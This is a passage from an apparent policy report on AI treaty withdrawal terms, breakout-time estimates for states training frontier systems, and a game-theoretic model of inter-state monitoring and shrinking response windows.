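Drafters can avoid many of these legal arguments by writing clear withdrawal terms into the agreement, as most treaties do. Helfer (2005), in *Exiting Treaties*, counted 1,547 withdrawals from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004, compared with 32,021 ratifications. Only 3.5% of the treaties signed in that period lost a member, but from 1975 onwards a state left some treaty about once every ten days.

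Helfer, an American law professor, describes a trade-off between getting states to join and keeping them in. An easy exit makes joining less risky, so more states sign and they may promise more. But it also lets them leave whenever compliance becomes inconvenient, and members who expect departures will spend less on complying. Few governments would move all their chips into monitored data centres if they thought a rival might leave next year. If the exit terms are too strict, governments may refuse to sign, or may sign and then cheat when compliance becomes more burdensome.

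Two AI proposals strike this balance very differently:

| | Scher and colleagues (Article XV) | Finke |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Unlimited | Five years, with a possible two-year extension |
| Grounds for leaving | Extraordinary events | Extraordinary events |
| Notice | 12 months | 4 months |
| Duties during notice | Give up chip clusters and chip-making equipment | None specified |
| After exit | Others may still act against a superintelligence project | None specified |
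| Changing the limits | Review conference every three years | A new organisation proposes conditions for raising them |

Scher and colleagues imagine a coalition that controls the world's supply of AI chips. Finke deliberately assumes a weaker one, in which outsiders can still get chips and members can't switch off one another's. Much of their disagreement follows from this difference.

### How long the agreement lasts

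A fixed term makes an agreement easier to sign, because each government knows when its commitment ends. Under Finke's plan, the parties would spend the five years setting up an organisation to propose conditions for raising the training limit. If they couldn't agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

Finke concedes that, with a known end date, developers who expect no renewal would use the time to get ready, and companies would know exactly when to lobby. A government that wants the limit gone can also end it without giving notice or reasons, by not agreeing to an extension. New START lapsed in much this way in 2026.

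An unlimited term avoids the deadline, but the treaty may go out of date. Helfer found that 14% of the treaties from 1945 to 1949 had lost at least one member, a much higher share than for recent treaties. Older treaties have had more time to lose members, but some had probably become obsolete. A limit measured in FLOP would become obsolete much faster than most. The Non-Proliferation Treaty began with a 25-year term, and its members made it permanent in 1995, once they had seen how it worked.

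Drafters can also set a minimum stay. The Paris climate agreement barred withdrawal for its first three years and then required a year's notice, so the United States announced in June 2017 that it would leave but remained a member until November 2020. A minimum stay would protect an AI agreement while the parties were still moving chips and learning to check on one another, but it would do little about a government that stayed in and stopped complying.

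### Grounds, and who judges them

Most treaties let a member leave without giving a reason. Arms control treaties are stricter, but Helfer notes that they let the departing state decide for itself whether the permitted grounds exist. Scher and colleagues copy this formula, but unlike the Non-Proliferation Treaty, their Article XV does not require the state to describe the events that made it leave. That seems a mistake, because a written explanation gives the other parties something to dispute or fix. If a government says it is leaving because an outsider is building a huge data centre, the others can at least try to stop the construction.

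Drafters could let a council or court judge the grounds instead. The United States and China seem very unlikely to agree to that, and a government that lost the ruling could leave anyway. In the 1950s the Soviet Union and its allies left the World Health Organization, whose constitution had no exit clause. They returned within a few years and accepted the organisation's view that they had only stopped taking part. Helfer takes such cases as a sign that barring withdrawal may not be the best way to keep states cooperating. A state that left an AI treaty for a few years could have enough time to build a system the treaty forbids.

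Some treaties delay withdrawal in wartime. Under the Geneva Conventions, a state at war that gives notice remains a party until peace is concluded. That makes sense for rules about treating prisoners, which matter most in war. A similar rule in an AI agreement would probably lead a government at war to suspend the agreement, as Ukraine did with the landmine treaty.

### Length and recipients of notice

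Notice periods range from 90 days in the Chemical Weapons Convention to a year in the Outer Space Treaty and two years in the Washington Naval Treaty. Koremenos and Nau (2010), in *Exit, No Exit*, studied 86 agreements and found longer notice periods where members had more to gain from breaking their promises. A member of an AI agreement could gain a great deal by training in secret while its rivals hold back, so their finding points towards a long notice period. Finke's four months, however, falls at the 28th percentile of the same 86 agreements.

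Finke gets the figure by asking what a member with a good reason to leave would need. In Finke's scenario, an outsider is building a data centre that it could finish in about four months. A member that had to give 12 months' notice would still be bound by the limit when the data centre opened. Even four months' notice is tight, since the members first have to notice the construction and decide to respond. If that took two months, the data centre would open two months before the member was free of the limit.

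Scher and colleagues chose 12 months to give the departing state time to dismantle its chip clusters under supervision. Finke acknowledges that the case for four months assumes members can't reliably predict or prevent a non-member's build-up. If members controlled chip sales, as Scher and colleagues propose, outsiders could rarely surprise them and a longer period would be safe. But a 12-month wait might itself drive members to cheat if outsiders could buy chips freely.

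Under Article XV, a withdrawing state notifies only the agreement's technical body, which must share everything it receives with the United States and China, so other members might hear about the withdrawal late. Sending the notice to every party would have no drawback. Notifying the UN Security Council too, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires, would add little because the United States and China can each veto anything it might do.

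A state should also be able to cancel its notice. Helfer mentions that the United States once gave notice that it would leave the Warsaw Convention on airline liability, got the rule changes it wanted and cancelled the notice before it took effect. Time that passed under a cancelled notice should not count towards a later one, or a state could copy North Korea by cancelling with one day left and later claiming it can leave on one day's notice.

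### What the notice period buys

Suppose a member has one large data centre and can add another of the same size every four months. Training a frontier system takes it six months with one data centre, three with two, and so on. It announces its withdrawal at the start of month 1 and begins preparing that day. Its rival takes a month to decide, then gives notice too and prepares in the same way. These numbers are illustrative and are meant to show how the terms interact.

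| Terms | Leaver's data centres when notice ends | Leaver finishes training after | Rival finishes after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months, free to build | 2 | 7 months | 8 months |
| 12 months, free to build | 4 | 13.5 months | 14.5 months |
| 12 months, no new building | 1 | 17 months | 18 months |
| 12 months, chips given up | 0 | Only once it finds new chips | Probably stays in |

Lengthening the notice period by eight months gives the remaining parties only six and a half more months of warning, because the leaver uses the time to build. Forbidding building during the notice period gains them ten months. In each of the first three cases, the rival finishes one month behind the leaver because it takes a month to decide and then has to serve its own notice. A longer period gives the rival more time to negotiate, impose sanctions or organise sabotage, but does not help it catch up.

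Drafters can fix this by letting the other parties suspend their own obligations on the day the leaver becomes free. The Washington Naval Treaty went further: one party's notice ended the treaty for everyone. If only the leaver were banned from building, its rival could add data centres from the second month, start training when the leaver did and finish in under 14 months, about three months before the leaver. A government that expected to lose the race would have much less reason to start it. But the remaining parties might then race too, which the agreement exists to prevent, so suspension should be optional.

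### Duties during notice

Under Article XV, a departing state must help inspectors certify that it will be unable to train or run dangerous AI systems after it leaves. It must move all chip clusters above the 16-chip threshold and all advanced chip-making equipment to a place outside its territory that the Executive Council approves, or permanently disable them. Scher and colleagues say these measures go beyond what they readily found in earlier treaties.

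A state that planned to race would have no reason to hand over its chips, but missing a deadline to do so would break the treaty while it was still in force. That would give the other parties a legal grievance, which preparing within the rules would not. Article XV sets no deadlines within the 12 months, so a state could promise to cooperate, do nothing until the last week and then refuse. Drafters should put the first deadline early.

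Another gap is that the Executive Council acts only by consensus, so a departing founder could block every storage site proposed for its chips. The European Union avoids a similar problem by excluding a departing member from the other members' decisions about its departure. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a companion to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has a 15-member council that decides mostly by majority, so no single state could block a decision.

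### Duties after exit

A state that leaves a treaty is normally no longer bound by it, but drafters can include duties that continue after withdrawal. The Energy Charter Treaty, which protects foreign investment in energy, continues to cover existing investments for 20 years after a member leaves.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues lets the other parties keep the right to sabotage or strike a former member's projects if there is credible evidence that it is trying to build superintelligence. They cite the UN sanctions on North Korea as a precedent, but a weak one, because the Security Council acted under the UN Charter, which still bound North Korea. Parties to the draft treaty also promise not to retaliate against justified strikes, but Article XV does not clearly extend that promise to a state that has left. A government that had just withdrawn would almost certainly deny that the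 promise still bound it.

More modest duties might last better after a withdrawal. A former member could have to protect secrets it learned from inspections and refuse to pass chips or trained models to outsiders. Anyone could check this only if the former member still had to admit inspectors, and drafters could extend that duty for a year after exit. A hostile government would probably refuse to admit them, though its refusal would at least warn the other members.

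### Chips and equipment

The agreement has to settle in advance what happens to a withdrawing country's hardware. Scher and colleagues mention three options that are stronger than what their own text provides. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut off the other's clusters, or make new chips depend on regular approval from several parties. They could also put important data centres in third countries, which could confiscate them if the owner left. This last option works only if the host is strong enough to refuse a superpower, and few countries are.

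If a state does have to give up its chips, storing them is better than destroying them, because it can get them back if it cancels its withdrawal notice. A government that has destroyed its data centres in the third month gains little by cancelling in the sixth.

The burden also varies greatly between countries. A state with a few rented clusters could leave without losing much. South Korea, whose companies make much of the advanced memory that AI chips need, might have to give up factories its economy depends on. The companion draft has a similar effect on any state that leaves, because it allows only members to own or operate chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised.

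### Review dates and planned relaxation

A member has less reason to leave if it expects the limit to rise once that is safe. Yet Finke found that none of eight earlier agreements, from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement, said what would count as success and end the treaty.

Scher and colleagues propose a review conference every three years and say the interval may need to be shorter. All members can attend, but only the Executive Council can amend the agreement. Scher and colleagues would lift the halt if experts agreed that alignment methods worked, strong controls existed on misuse and on the spread of dangerous AI, and the world had a single, cautious AI project under global monitoring.

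Finke wants any such condition to track the real danger and be easy to check, but these aims conflict. Governments could easily count AI accidents, for instance, but a few years without accidents under a training limit would be weak evidence of what would happen without the limit. Anyone who wanted to keep the limit could also cause an accident on purpose. Expert judgement tracks the danger more closely, but a government may reject the experts' verdict.

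Finke therefore leaves the conditions to a new organisation. The model is the 1985 convention on the ozone layer, whose members promised research first and agreed binding cuts in the Montreal Protocol two years later. Finke reverses the order because AI moves too fast to wait. The limits apply from the start, and the parties settle later how to relax them. This seems the better approach, but the agreement should not end if the parties fail to agree. Under Finke's terms, a government that wanted to be free of the limits could reject every proposal for five years and then refuse an extension. If the existing limits continued until the parties agreed to change them, that government would gain nothing by blocking proposals.

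### Strict terms and the willingness to join

Critics of the MIRI draft doubt that a superpower would sign an agreement that it could leave only by giving up its AI industry. According to *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law*, a state that expects to grow stronger loses more by accepting a costly exit, since it could otherwise use its strength later to get better terms. It will want an easier exit or a larger share of the benefits. Both the United States and China may expect to grow stronger.

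Some evidence points the other way. In *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement signature preferences*, Peacock, Morin and Tremblay-Auger (2020) studied 619 environmental agreements and found that states were more likely to sign those with longer notice periods. A long notice period also binds a government's rivals, so it protects each member against a sudden departure. The result should carry over to AI fairly well, because in both cases a state can gain by leaving restraint to others. But few of the agreements had long notice periods, and waiting an extra year is a far smaller burden on a government than surrendering its chips. Peacock and colleagues also found that states preferred the kinds of withdrawal clause they had signed before, which counts against a clause as new as Article XV.

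Strict exit terms could also encourage cheating. Under Article XV, a state that leaves honestly loses all its large clusters, while a state that cheats keeps them unless it is caught, and even then the Executive Council may choose not to demand them. Because the Council needs consensus, a founder could veto its own punishment. The United States or China might therefore lose less by cheating than by leaving. Drafters who adopt strict exit terms have to make the penalties for cheating harsher than those for leaving and at least as certain, which is a reason to agree on automatic penalties in advance.

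MIRI replies that strict exit terms might not put a government off once the coalition exists. Members could use its computing clusters for beneficial AI, and poorer members would get technical help and pay less of the cost. Outsiders would get no new chips, and their old ones would gradually wear out, so a government would be choosing between membership and very little AI.

That is a good answer for most countries, which have few chips and can't make their own. It's weaker for the two founders. The United States has its own chip designers and China is building its own industry, so neither would join to get hardware. They would sign only if they feared superintelligence, or each other, enough to accept limits on themselves. A government that frightened might accept Article XV, but a less worried one would probably insist on milder terms.

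### A model clause

The clause below is a compromise between the two drafts. It delays a departing state and lets rivals keep pace, but doesn't take away the state's own chips.

1. *This agreement has no end date. The parties review its limits every two years, and the existing limits apply until they agree on new ones.* AI changes too fast for longer gaps, and no party can end the limits by refusing to agree.
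2. *A party may withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events connected with this agreement have jeopardised its supreme interests.* Governments know this wording and would probably not let anyone else judge their security.
3. *It gives every party and the technical body 12 months' written notice, describes the events, and meets the other parties within two weeks.* The others need time to respond and may be able to remove the cause.
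4. *During that time it adds no AI chips or data centres and continues to admit inspectors.* Otherwise the leaver would use the notice period to build. Governments that share MIRI's view of the danger should add the surrender of chips, with the first deadline in the second month.
5. *If the technical body confirms that a non-party is preparing to train above the limit, notice is four months and line 4's ban on building does not apply.* This covers Finke's scenario without giving every leaver a quick exit.
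6. *The withdrawing party has no vote on matters concerning its withdrawal.* A founder could otherwise block every decision about its own departure.
7. *It may cancel its notice, but the time already served does not count towards a later one.* The parties can bargain, and nobody can store up notice and leave overnight.
8. *Any other party may suspend its obligations from the day the withdrawal takes effect, or from the day the withdrawing party breaks line 4.* Rivals don't have to serve notice of their own before they can respond.
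9. *On leaving, the party loses access to shared data centres and returns any equipment that other parties lent it.* Access to chips is a reason to stay only if leaving ends it.
10. *For one year after leaving, it admits inspectors and passes no chips or models to non-parties. It remains responsible for earlier breaches.* The others can check what it is doing during the most dangerous months, and a state can't escape the penalty for cheating by withdrawing.

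## Estimating how fast a departing state could train a frontier system

Whether 12 months' notice is long enough depends on how fast the departing state could train a forbidden system. An analyst can estimate this much as nuclear analysts estimate the time to build a bomb, by choosing the capability that counts as forbidden, listing what the state still has, and working out how long each missing step would take. The state needs chips, buildings with enough power and cooling, the weights of existing models, engineers and training data. It can start at once if it has all of these, and if it lacks several, the delay is usually shorter than the missing steps added together, because it can order chips while it constructs the building.

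### Reaching the limit

For a state that has the chips, the length of a training run is a simple division:

training time = FLOP needed ÷ (number of chips × peak speed of each chip × share of that speed achieved)

An H100 does about 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers and about twice as many on less precise 8-bit numbers. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit numbers and half of peak speed. At that rate, 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach the 10^24 limit. Using 16-bit numbers would double both times. The table applies the 8-bit rate to larger clusters.

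| H100-equivalents | Time to 10^24 FLOP (the limit) | Time to 10^27 FLOP | Time to 10^28 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | 2,000 years | 20,000 years |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 32 years | 320 years |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 117 days | 3.2 years |
| 1.1 million (the largest data centre in 2026) | 15 minutes | 11 days | 3.5 months |

A state that keeps its chips therefore needs almost no time to exceed the limit itself. Even 1,000 H100s, which cost about $31 million in 2025, would be enough to exceed it in the two weeks between inspections.

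The breakout time that matters is how long a state needs to get from the limit to a system that threatens other states. Passing the limit is not yet dangerous, because the limit is deliberately low. By mid-2025 developers had already trained 50 to 100 models above it.

The largest training run that Epoch AI had estimated by July 2026 was for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 500 times the limit. Epoch also finds that frontier training compute grows about fivefold a year. If that has continued since Grok 4 came out in July 2025, a frontier run now uses around 5 × 10^27 FLOP. A state with 100,000 H100s could train a dangerous system in four months if the danger starts at 10^27 FLOP, but would need more than three years if it starts at 10^28.

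If the state's own developers had frontier models, it could also train those further instead of starting from nothing. With 100,000 H100s, it would reach the draft's limit on post-training in 17 minutes. A country without its own developers could start from openly released models, the best of which are some months behind the frontier.

Scher and colleagues call the rate in the table optimistic. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assume that chips achieve only 15 to 35% of their 16-bit peak speed in the main training run. At those speeds, 100,000 chips would need between 11 months and just over two years to do 10^27 FLOP, instead of 117 days. They assume 5 to 20% for reinforcement learning, a stage of post-training in which the model practises tasks and is trained to repeat what worked. Their figures are for the H800, a version of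 the H100 with slower connections, so H100s would probably do somewhat better. A government worried about a rival should still plan around the table's faster rate, since overestimating the rival's speed would do less harm than underestimating it.

### If the chips are gone

The MIRI draft would make a departing state give up its large clusters. The length of the resulting delay would depend on what else the state kept and who would sell it more chips.

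Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world's stock of AI compute at 17.1 million H100-equivalents. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, about 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Applied to Stanford's total, those shares give the United States about 12 million H100-equivalents, China 1.7 million and all other countries about three million. Epoch's estimate that smuggled chips make up roughly a third of China's total implies that China had about two million at the end of 2025, so the two sources roughly agree. Such figures go out of date quickly. Epoch AI expects NVIDIA's 2026 production alone to add 23 million H100-equivalents, more than Stanford's total.

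A state that gave up its chips but kept the buildings would only have to refit the buildings. Epoch AI allows 150 days between finishing a data centre's roof and switching the centre on, which includes fitting out the interior and installing the racks of chips and the network.

Building from bare ground usually takes longer. The quickest case is Colossus 1 in Tennessee, which xAI reportedly built in 122 days after being told to expect two years, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. It opened with about 100,000 H100-equivalents. The same report gives a projected build time of around two years for Stargate Abilene in Texas, which OpenAI uses and which is about ten times as large. Finke gives 12 months for the fastest planned site that would draw a gigawatt, about as much power as Seattle uses. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers*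 (2026) reported that the gigawatt-scale sites Epoch tracks take from just over a year to about 3.6 years between construction and operation.

Getting electricity can take longer than constructing the building. Lovely (2026), in *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?*, reports an average wait of four years in the United States. Companies have to wait their turn, but a government in a hurry could put its own project first. It could also generate power on site, as Abilene initially does with natural gas. One gigawatt is about 0.2% of the average power generated in the United States and about 3% of Britain's, so most rich countries could supply a single site. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimates the cost at about $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for chips and other computing hardware.

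Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre in the world, shows how much time a state could save by starting to train before it finished building. According to Epoch AI's records, the site had no computing capacity at the end of February 2025, 280,000 H100-equivalents that October, 560,000 the next April and about 1.1 million in July 2026. A developer that waited for the whole site before starting a run of 10^28 FLOP would have finished in October 2026, nearly 20 months after the end of February 2025. If it had started with the first chips and added the rest as they arrived, it would have finished in July, after about 17 months. The actual saving would probably be smaller, because engineers would find it hard to enlarge a run in progress and would need some of the chips for experiments.

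### Buying and making chips

At its 2026 production rate, NVIDIA would take about two and a half weeks to make enough chips to fill a site the size of Colossus 2. For a state that could still buy chips, getting them would delay the project much less than constructing the building, even allowing for delivery and installation. But if Taiwan and the Netherlands kept to the agreement, they could withhold TSMC's chips and ASML's machines and leave even the United States short of chips.

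China has gone furthest in making its own AI chips. Epoch estimates that Huawei, its main chip designer, will make the equivalent of about 880,000 H100s in 2026, less than 4% of NVIDIA's output. Much of that depends on foreign parts that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled, especially high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy. Chinese factories make enough of this memory for only about 240,000 of Huawei's newest chips a year, each about half as fast as an H100. Huawei also makes chips with slower memory, but it designed them mainly for running models rather than training them.

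If China lost its existing chips and could import no parts, it would have about 120,000 H100-equivalents suited to training after a year. If it added each new chip to a single training run as soon as the chip was ready, it would reach 10^28 FLOP in a little over two years at Scher and colleagues' per-chip speed, or in four to five years at a quarter of that speed. Chip output will probably grow, which would shorten both times, but Epoch expects Huawei's chips to trail NVIDIA's by three to four years until at least 2030.

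A departing state could get chips much faster by buying them than by making them. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that if the United States sold China three million of NVIDIA's H200 chips in 2026, China would gain more compute than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. A single supplier that sold chips when others refused could undo most of the delay that giving up chips was meant to cause.

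### Research time

Before the final training run, developers test ideas at small scale, generate artificial training data and train models that they never release. Denain and Wu estimated that final runs took up 9.6% of research spending on compute at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, using OpenAI's figures for 2024 and the two Chinese developers' stock-market filings. A whole programme therefore costs roughly four to ten times as much as its final run. On 100,000 H100s, a system whose final run took 117 days would need from 17 months to more than three years of chip time in total.

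That is probably too long for a state in a hurry, because these companies were developing several models at once. A state that wanted one system could drop the other projects and copy methods that already work. Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to need fewer experiments because they can copy such methods. MiniMax's figure fits that expectation and Z.ai's doesn't, but three companies are too few to show whether it is right.

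Better methods would shorten the programme. If engineers could train the same system with a third of the compute, which is about a year's progress on the historical trend, the 117 days would fall to 39. Progress can be faster in some areas. The Stanford report says that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, which has nearly 90 times fewer weights than Grok 4, matched it on several benchmarks because its developers had carefully selected and cleaned the training data. The smaller model didn't necessarily take 90 times less compute to train, and it may not match Grok 4 on other benchmarks, but the example suggests that a state could gain a lot from better data without extra chips.

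Developers already use their AI models to write code and run experiments for the next ones, so a state that keeps its best models keeps some of its research capacity. It needs chips to run them, though, so giving up its chips would slow research as well as training.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how AI research speeds up as AI gets better at helping with it. The model starts with AI that automates the engineering work of AI research and ends with AI that beats human scientists in every field. Gan assumes that, for the same compute, research goes ten times as fast at the end as at the start. At full speed this progression takes 18 months, a figure from the AI Futures Project, and the second half of the progress takes only the last three. Gan presents these numbers as an illustration, not an estimate. If they are even roughly right, a state that broke out near the end of this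 progression could finish within weeks.

### Three kinds of state

These ranges are rough judgements for training a system somewhat beyond today's frontier, which would take roughly 10^28 FLOP from scratch, or perhaps 10^27 if a state continued from an existing frontier model. The low ends assume Scher and colleagues' chip speed and few new experiments. The high ends assume about a quarter of that speed, slower construction or more research. The last column uses Scher and colleagues' estimate for a state that has lost both its chips and the factories that make them.

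| | Keeps its chips | Loses its chips but can still get new ones | Loses its chips and all supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2 to 12 months | 9 months to 3 years | A decade or more |
| China | 6 months to 2 years | 2 to 5 years | A decade or more |
| Country without a chip industry | 18 months to 5 years, if it hosts a very large data centre | Several years, through smuggling | A decade or more |

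Research would limit the United States more than chips would. Training an existing frontier model for another 10^27 FLOP would take about 11 days on Colossus 2, and most of the two months would go to experiments, post-training and testing. A run of 10^28 FLOP from scratch would take 14 months there at the slower speed, or less if engineers could split it between sites. If the country had given up its chips but kept the buildings, it would need about five months to refit a building and another three and a half months for training.

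China has about as many chips as a single large American developer. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using 1.7 million H100-equivalents in December 2025. China's chips are spread over smaller sites. Alibaba's data centre at Zhangbei had 130,000 H100-equivalents in January 2026, and Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts a large site in Inner Mongolia, built entirely with Chinese chips, at 81,000. At Zhangbei a training run of 10^27 FLOP would take three months and one of 10^28 about two and a half years, so the government would have to combine sites to stay within the range in the table. Compute also limits speed in Gan's model, where a country six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped, but 4.4 months if it has as much compute as the leader.

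Most countries without a chip industry have too little compute to matter, but a few host a great deal for foreign companies. A data centre at Nusajaya in Malaysia had 280,000 H100-equivalents in April 2026, more than twice as many as Zhangbei. If a government seized a site of that size, it could do 10^28 FLOP in about 14 months at the fast rate. The government would also need engineers with rare skills. The owners might be able to disable their chips, and they would certainly stop supplying parts and software. Because a host government could seize foreign-owned chips, an agreement should count the chips on a country's territory as well as those its companies own.

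If the country had no such site, it would have to smuggle chips. Chinese buyers have smuggled them on a large scale, but they could hide among many companies in a huge market. A smaller, closely watched country would probably get far fewer.

In the first column, the low end for the United States is shorter than the four months' notice that Finke proposes and much shorter than 12 months. When a state keeps its chips, the other parties would get most of their warning from the notice period and little from the difficulty of training the system. The model clause's ban on adding chips during the notice period would slow China and most other countries much more than the United States, which already has more chips than it needs.

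### How far the nuclear comparison holds

A nuclear breakout estimate is based on a material that inspectors can weigh. The IAEA could estimate Iran's stock of 60% enriched uranium to the nearest hundred grams. Inspectors could count declared chips almost as exactly, but estimates of smuggled chips are far rougher, and model weights and better algorithms have no mass to measure. Machine speed is also uncertain, more so for chips than for centrifuges. Heinonen's high and low figures for Iran's basic centrifuge differed by a third, while the assumptions of Scher and colleagues and of Denain and Wu imply useful speeds for the same kind of chip that differ by a factor of three to seven.

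Nuclear analysts know roughly how much uranium one bomb needs, and Heinonen's and Samore's figures differ by less than a tenth. Plausible estimates of how much training a dangerous AI system would take differ by a factor of ten or more, and a state might train one without meaning to. Breakout time for AI is therefore much less certain than it was for Iran, and negotiators should treat it as a range. AI also has no real equivalent of the months that engineers spend turning uranium into a weapon, because the chips that trained a system can start running it the same day.

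The last stretch can be the shortest in both uranium enrichment and AI development. Iran's 60% enriched uranium needed little more work to reach weapons grade, but having it did not make the centrifuges run faster. A better AI model can speed up its developers' work, so an agreement that stopped development close to the dangerous level would leave a shorter breakout time than one that stopped it earlier, even with the same number of chips.

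AI's civilian value makes it harder to limit than uranium enrichment. Iran could have bought fuel for its power station abroad, so the 2015 deal cut its enrichment without depriving anyone of electricity. OpenAI alone has around a billion users, and in 2025 it used about half of its compute to serve them. Governments will not want to switch these services off, so any agreement they would sign will probably leave millions of chips running. A state that used all of its chips for a forbidden training run would have to cut off its own businesses and citizens, which others would notice within hours. It could avoid that by using only some of them, since about 9% of Colossus 2 would be enough to pass the limit in three hours.

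Supply is the only respect in which AI is clearly easier to control. Iran and several other countries have learned to make their own centrifuges. No country can yet make the most advanced AI chips alone, and China, which has tried hardest, will probably not have its own version of the most advanced chip-making machines until after 2030. An agreement that took away a state's chips and kept it from buying more could leave it further from a frontier system than Iran was from a bomb in 2015, but only while the few countries that control the supply refused to sell.

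## Keeping the warning time long enough as AI advances

The ranges above are for a state that left today. Under an agreement that let data centres keep running, breakout time would get shorter every year even if nobody cheated, because a departing state would have more chips for a forbidden run and would need less compute for it. It could also run more copies of the permitted models to help with its research.

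The gains from chips and algorithms multiply. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, 100,000 H100s need 117 days for a run of 10^27 FLOP. If a state's chips doubled every year and the compute needed for the same result kept falling threefold a year, the run would take about 20 days after one year and just over three days after two years.

Plan A would let chips accumulate, with the world's compute growing about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that with ten times the compute, an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better successors, would go about five times as fast. Forethought, a research organisation, applies this estimate in its critique *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*. It calculates that the explosion would go 25 times as fast if the deal collapsed in 2033 and about 600 times as fast if it collapsed in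 2040. A year's progress would then take two weeks in the first case and as little as a day in the second. These figures extend one rough estimate a long way, but it is hard to dispute that more compute would make the explosion faster.

### A model of the shrinking window

Gan models what growing compute does to an agreement between two countries, one of them six months behind the other. Both pause at the point where AI can do the engineering work of AI research, but continue their safety research. Their compute keeps doubling every six months. Gan assumes four times the compute only doubles the speed of research, so each country's research capacity doubles every year.

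Suppose the follower secretly resumes while the leader stays paused. It advances through its own research and by copying what the leader has already worked out, which Gan calls diffusion. Copying goes quickly while the gap is wide and slows as it closes, so the follower has to do the last stretch mostly by itself. In the simplest version, where its own research goes at a constant speed:

catch-up time = ln(1 + u) ÷ δ

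Here ln is the natural logarithm and δ is the share of the remaining gap that copying closes each month. The ratio u is the speed of copying divided by the speed of the follower's own research when the leader stops. If copying starts 3.9 times as fast as research and closes 13% of the remaining gap each month, the follower needs about 12 months, twice its original lag. The 12-month figure is a judgement from the AI Futures Project, and Gan chose the other numbers to match it.

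In the full version, research speeds up as compute grows. A follower that starts cheating later has more compute to close the same gap, so it catches up sooner. It needs 12 months if it starts cheating when the pause begins, 8.6 months if it starts a year later, and 5.7 months if it starts two years later. Comparing the two countries' best models would not reveal this, because the gap between them stays the same.

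The other side also needs time to get its own programme going again:

response window = catch-up time − time needed to restart

An inspection standard can therefore become too weak without anyone relaxing it. Inspectors who took ten months to detect cheating would be just in time at the start of the pause. A year later, the follower would overtake the leader before the inspectors noticed.

### How much monitoring both sides would pay for

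Gan measures monitoring by how many times a month, on average, it would expose a country that was cheating. In arbitrary units, each country gets 2.5 if both comply and 1.0 if both race. A country that breaks out gets 3.2 if the other finds out too late. If the other finds out in time, it restarts and both race.

A successful cheat is 2.2 better off than in a race, while a country in an agreement that holds is 1.5 better off. Cheating therefore stops paying once the chance of getting away with it falls to 1.5 ÷ 2.2, or 68%. That sets a lower bound:

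monitoring ≥ ln(2.2 ÷ 1.5) ÷ response window

The upper bound comes from cost, because no country will spend more on monitoring than it gains by avoiding a race. Gan sets the cost at 27 units for monitoring that would expose a cheat once a month on average:

monitoring ≤ 1.5 ÷ 27

Each country will thus pay for at most 0.056 findings a month, or one every 18 months. With a 12-month window, deterrence needs only one every 31 months, so a deal is possible. The required rate rises as the window shrinks, and it reaches the most either country will pay for when the window is 6.9 months long. Assuming an instant restart, the follower's catch-up time falls to that length 18.9 months into the pause. After that, enough monitoring to deter cheating would cost more than the agreement is worth to either country.

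Even with enough monitoring to deter cheating in this sense, a government that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three. Cutting that chance to 5% would require a finding every four months even at the start, about 4.5 times as much monitoring as either country would pay for. Governments that thought a breakout could end in catastrophe would presumably pay more, but they would need far better inspection than Gan's example requires.

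### What moves the date

| Change to Gan's example | Last month in which cooperation holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It can't start |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | It can't start |
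| The leader's own breakout also gets faster as compute grows | 12.4 |
| AI progress at full speed takes 36 months instead of 18 | 19.1 |

If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation lasts almost to the end of the planned 36-month pause. By month 31.8, a country that cheated would no longer have time to catch up before the leader's scheduled restart. Matched safety research makes the pause safer, so each country gains more by complying, is willing to pay for more monitoring, and is less tempted to cheat.

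If the follower has as much compute as the leader, the 4.4-month window is too short for any deal at the original monitoring cost. Halving that cost would let an agreement start, but by Gan's formula it would last only about five months. Two powers with equal compute would therefore need cheap monitoring from the first day.

All of these inputs are illustrative, so the dates are not forecasts. Gan says that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and strategic control, and the cost of monitoring is also a chosen number. Gan also assumes that a country that detects cheating would actually restart, and counts being overtaken as a loss even if the leader would still reach the final milestone first.

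The claim that the window shrinks is better supported, because it depends only on compute continuing to grow. The model also assumes that algorithms don't improve on either side during the pause, so in practice the window could close faster than Gan calculates.

Gan's model has mixed implications for Plan A. Forethought reports that compute under the plan would grow by between 25% and 100% a year from 2034, compared with fourfold a year in Gan's example. At the middle of that range, the window would take about three times as long to shrink, nearly five years instead of 18.9 months, which is about as long as Plan A's pause. But Plan A would also raise China's compute to more than half of America's by 2040. In Gan's model, a rival that keeps pace through its own research on half the leader's compute catches up in six months, which is already too fast for the basic deal.

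### Ways to lengthen the time, and what they cost

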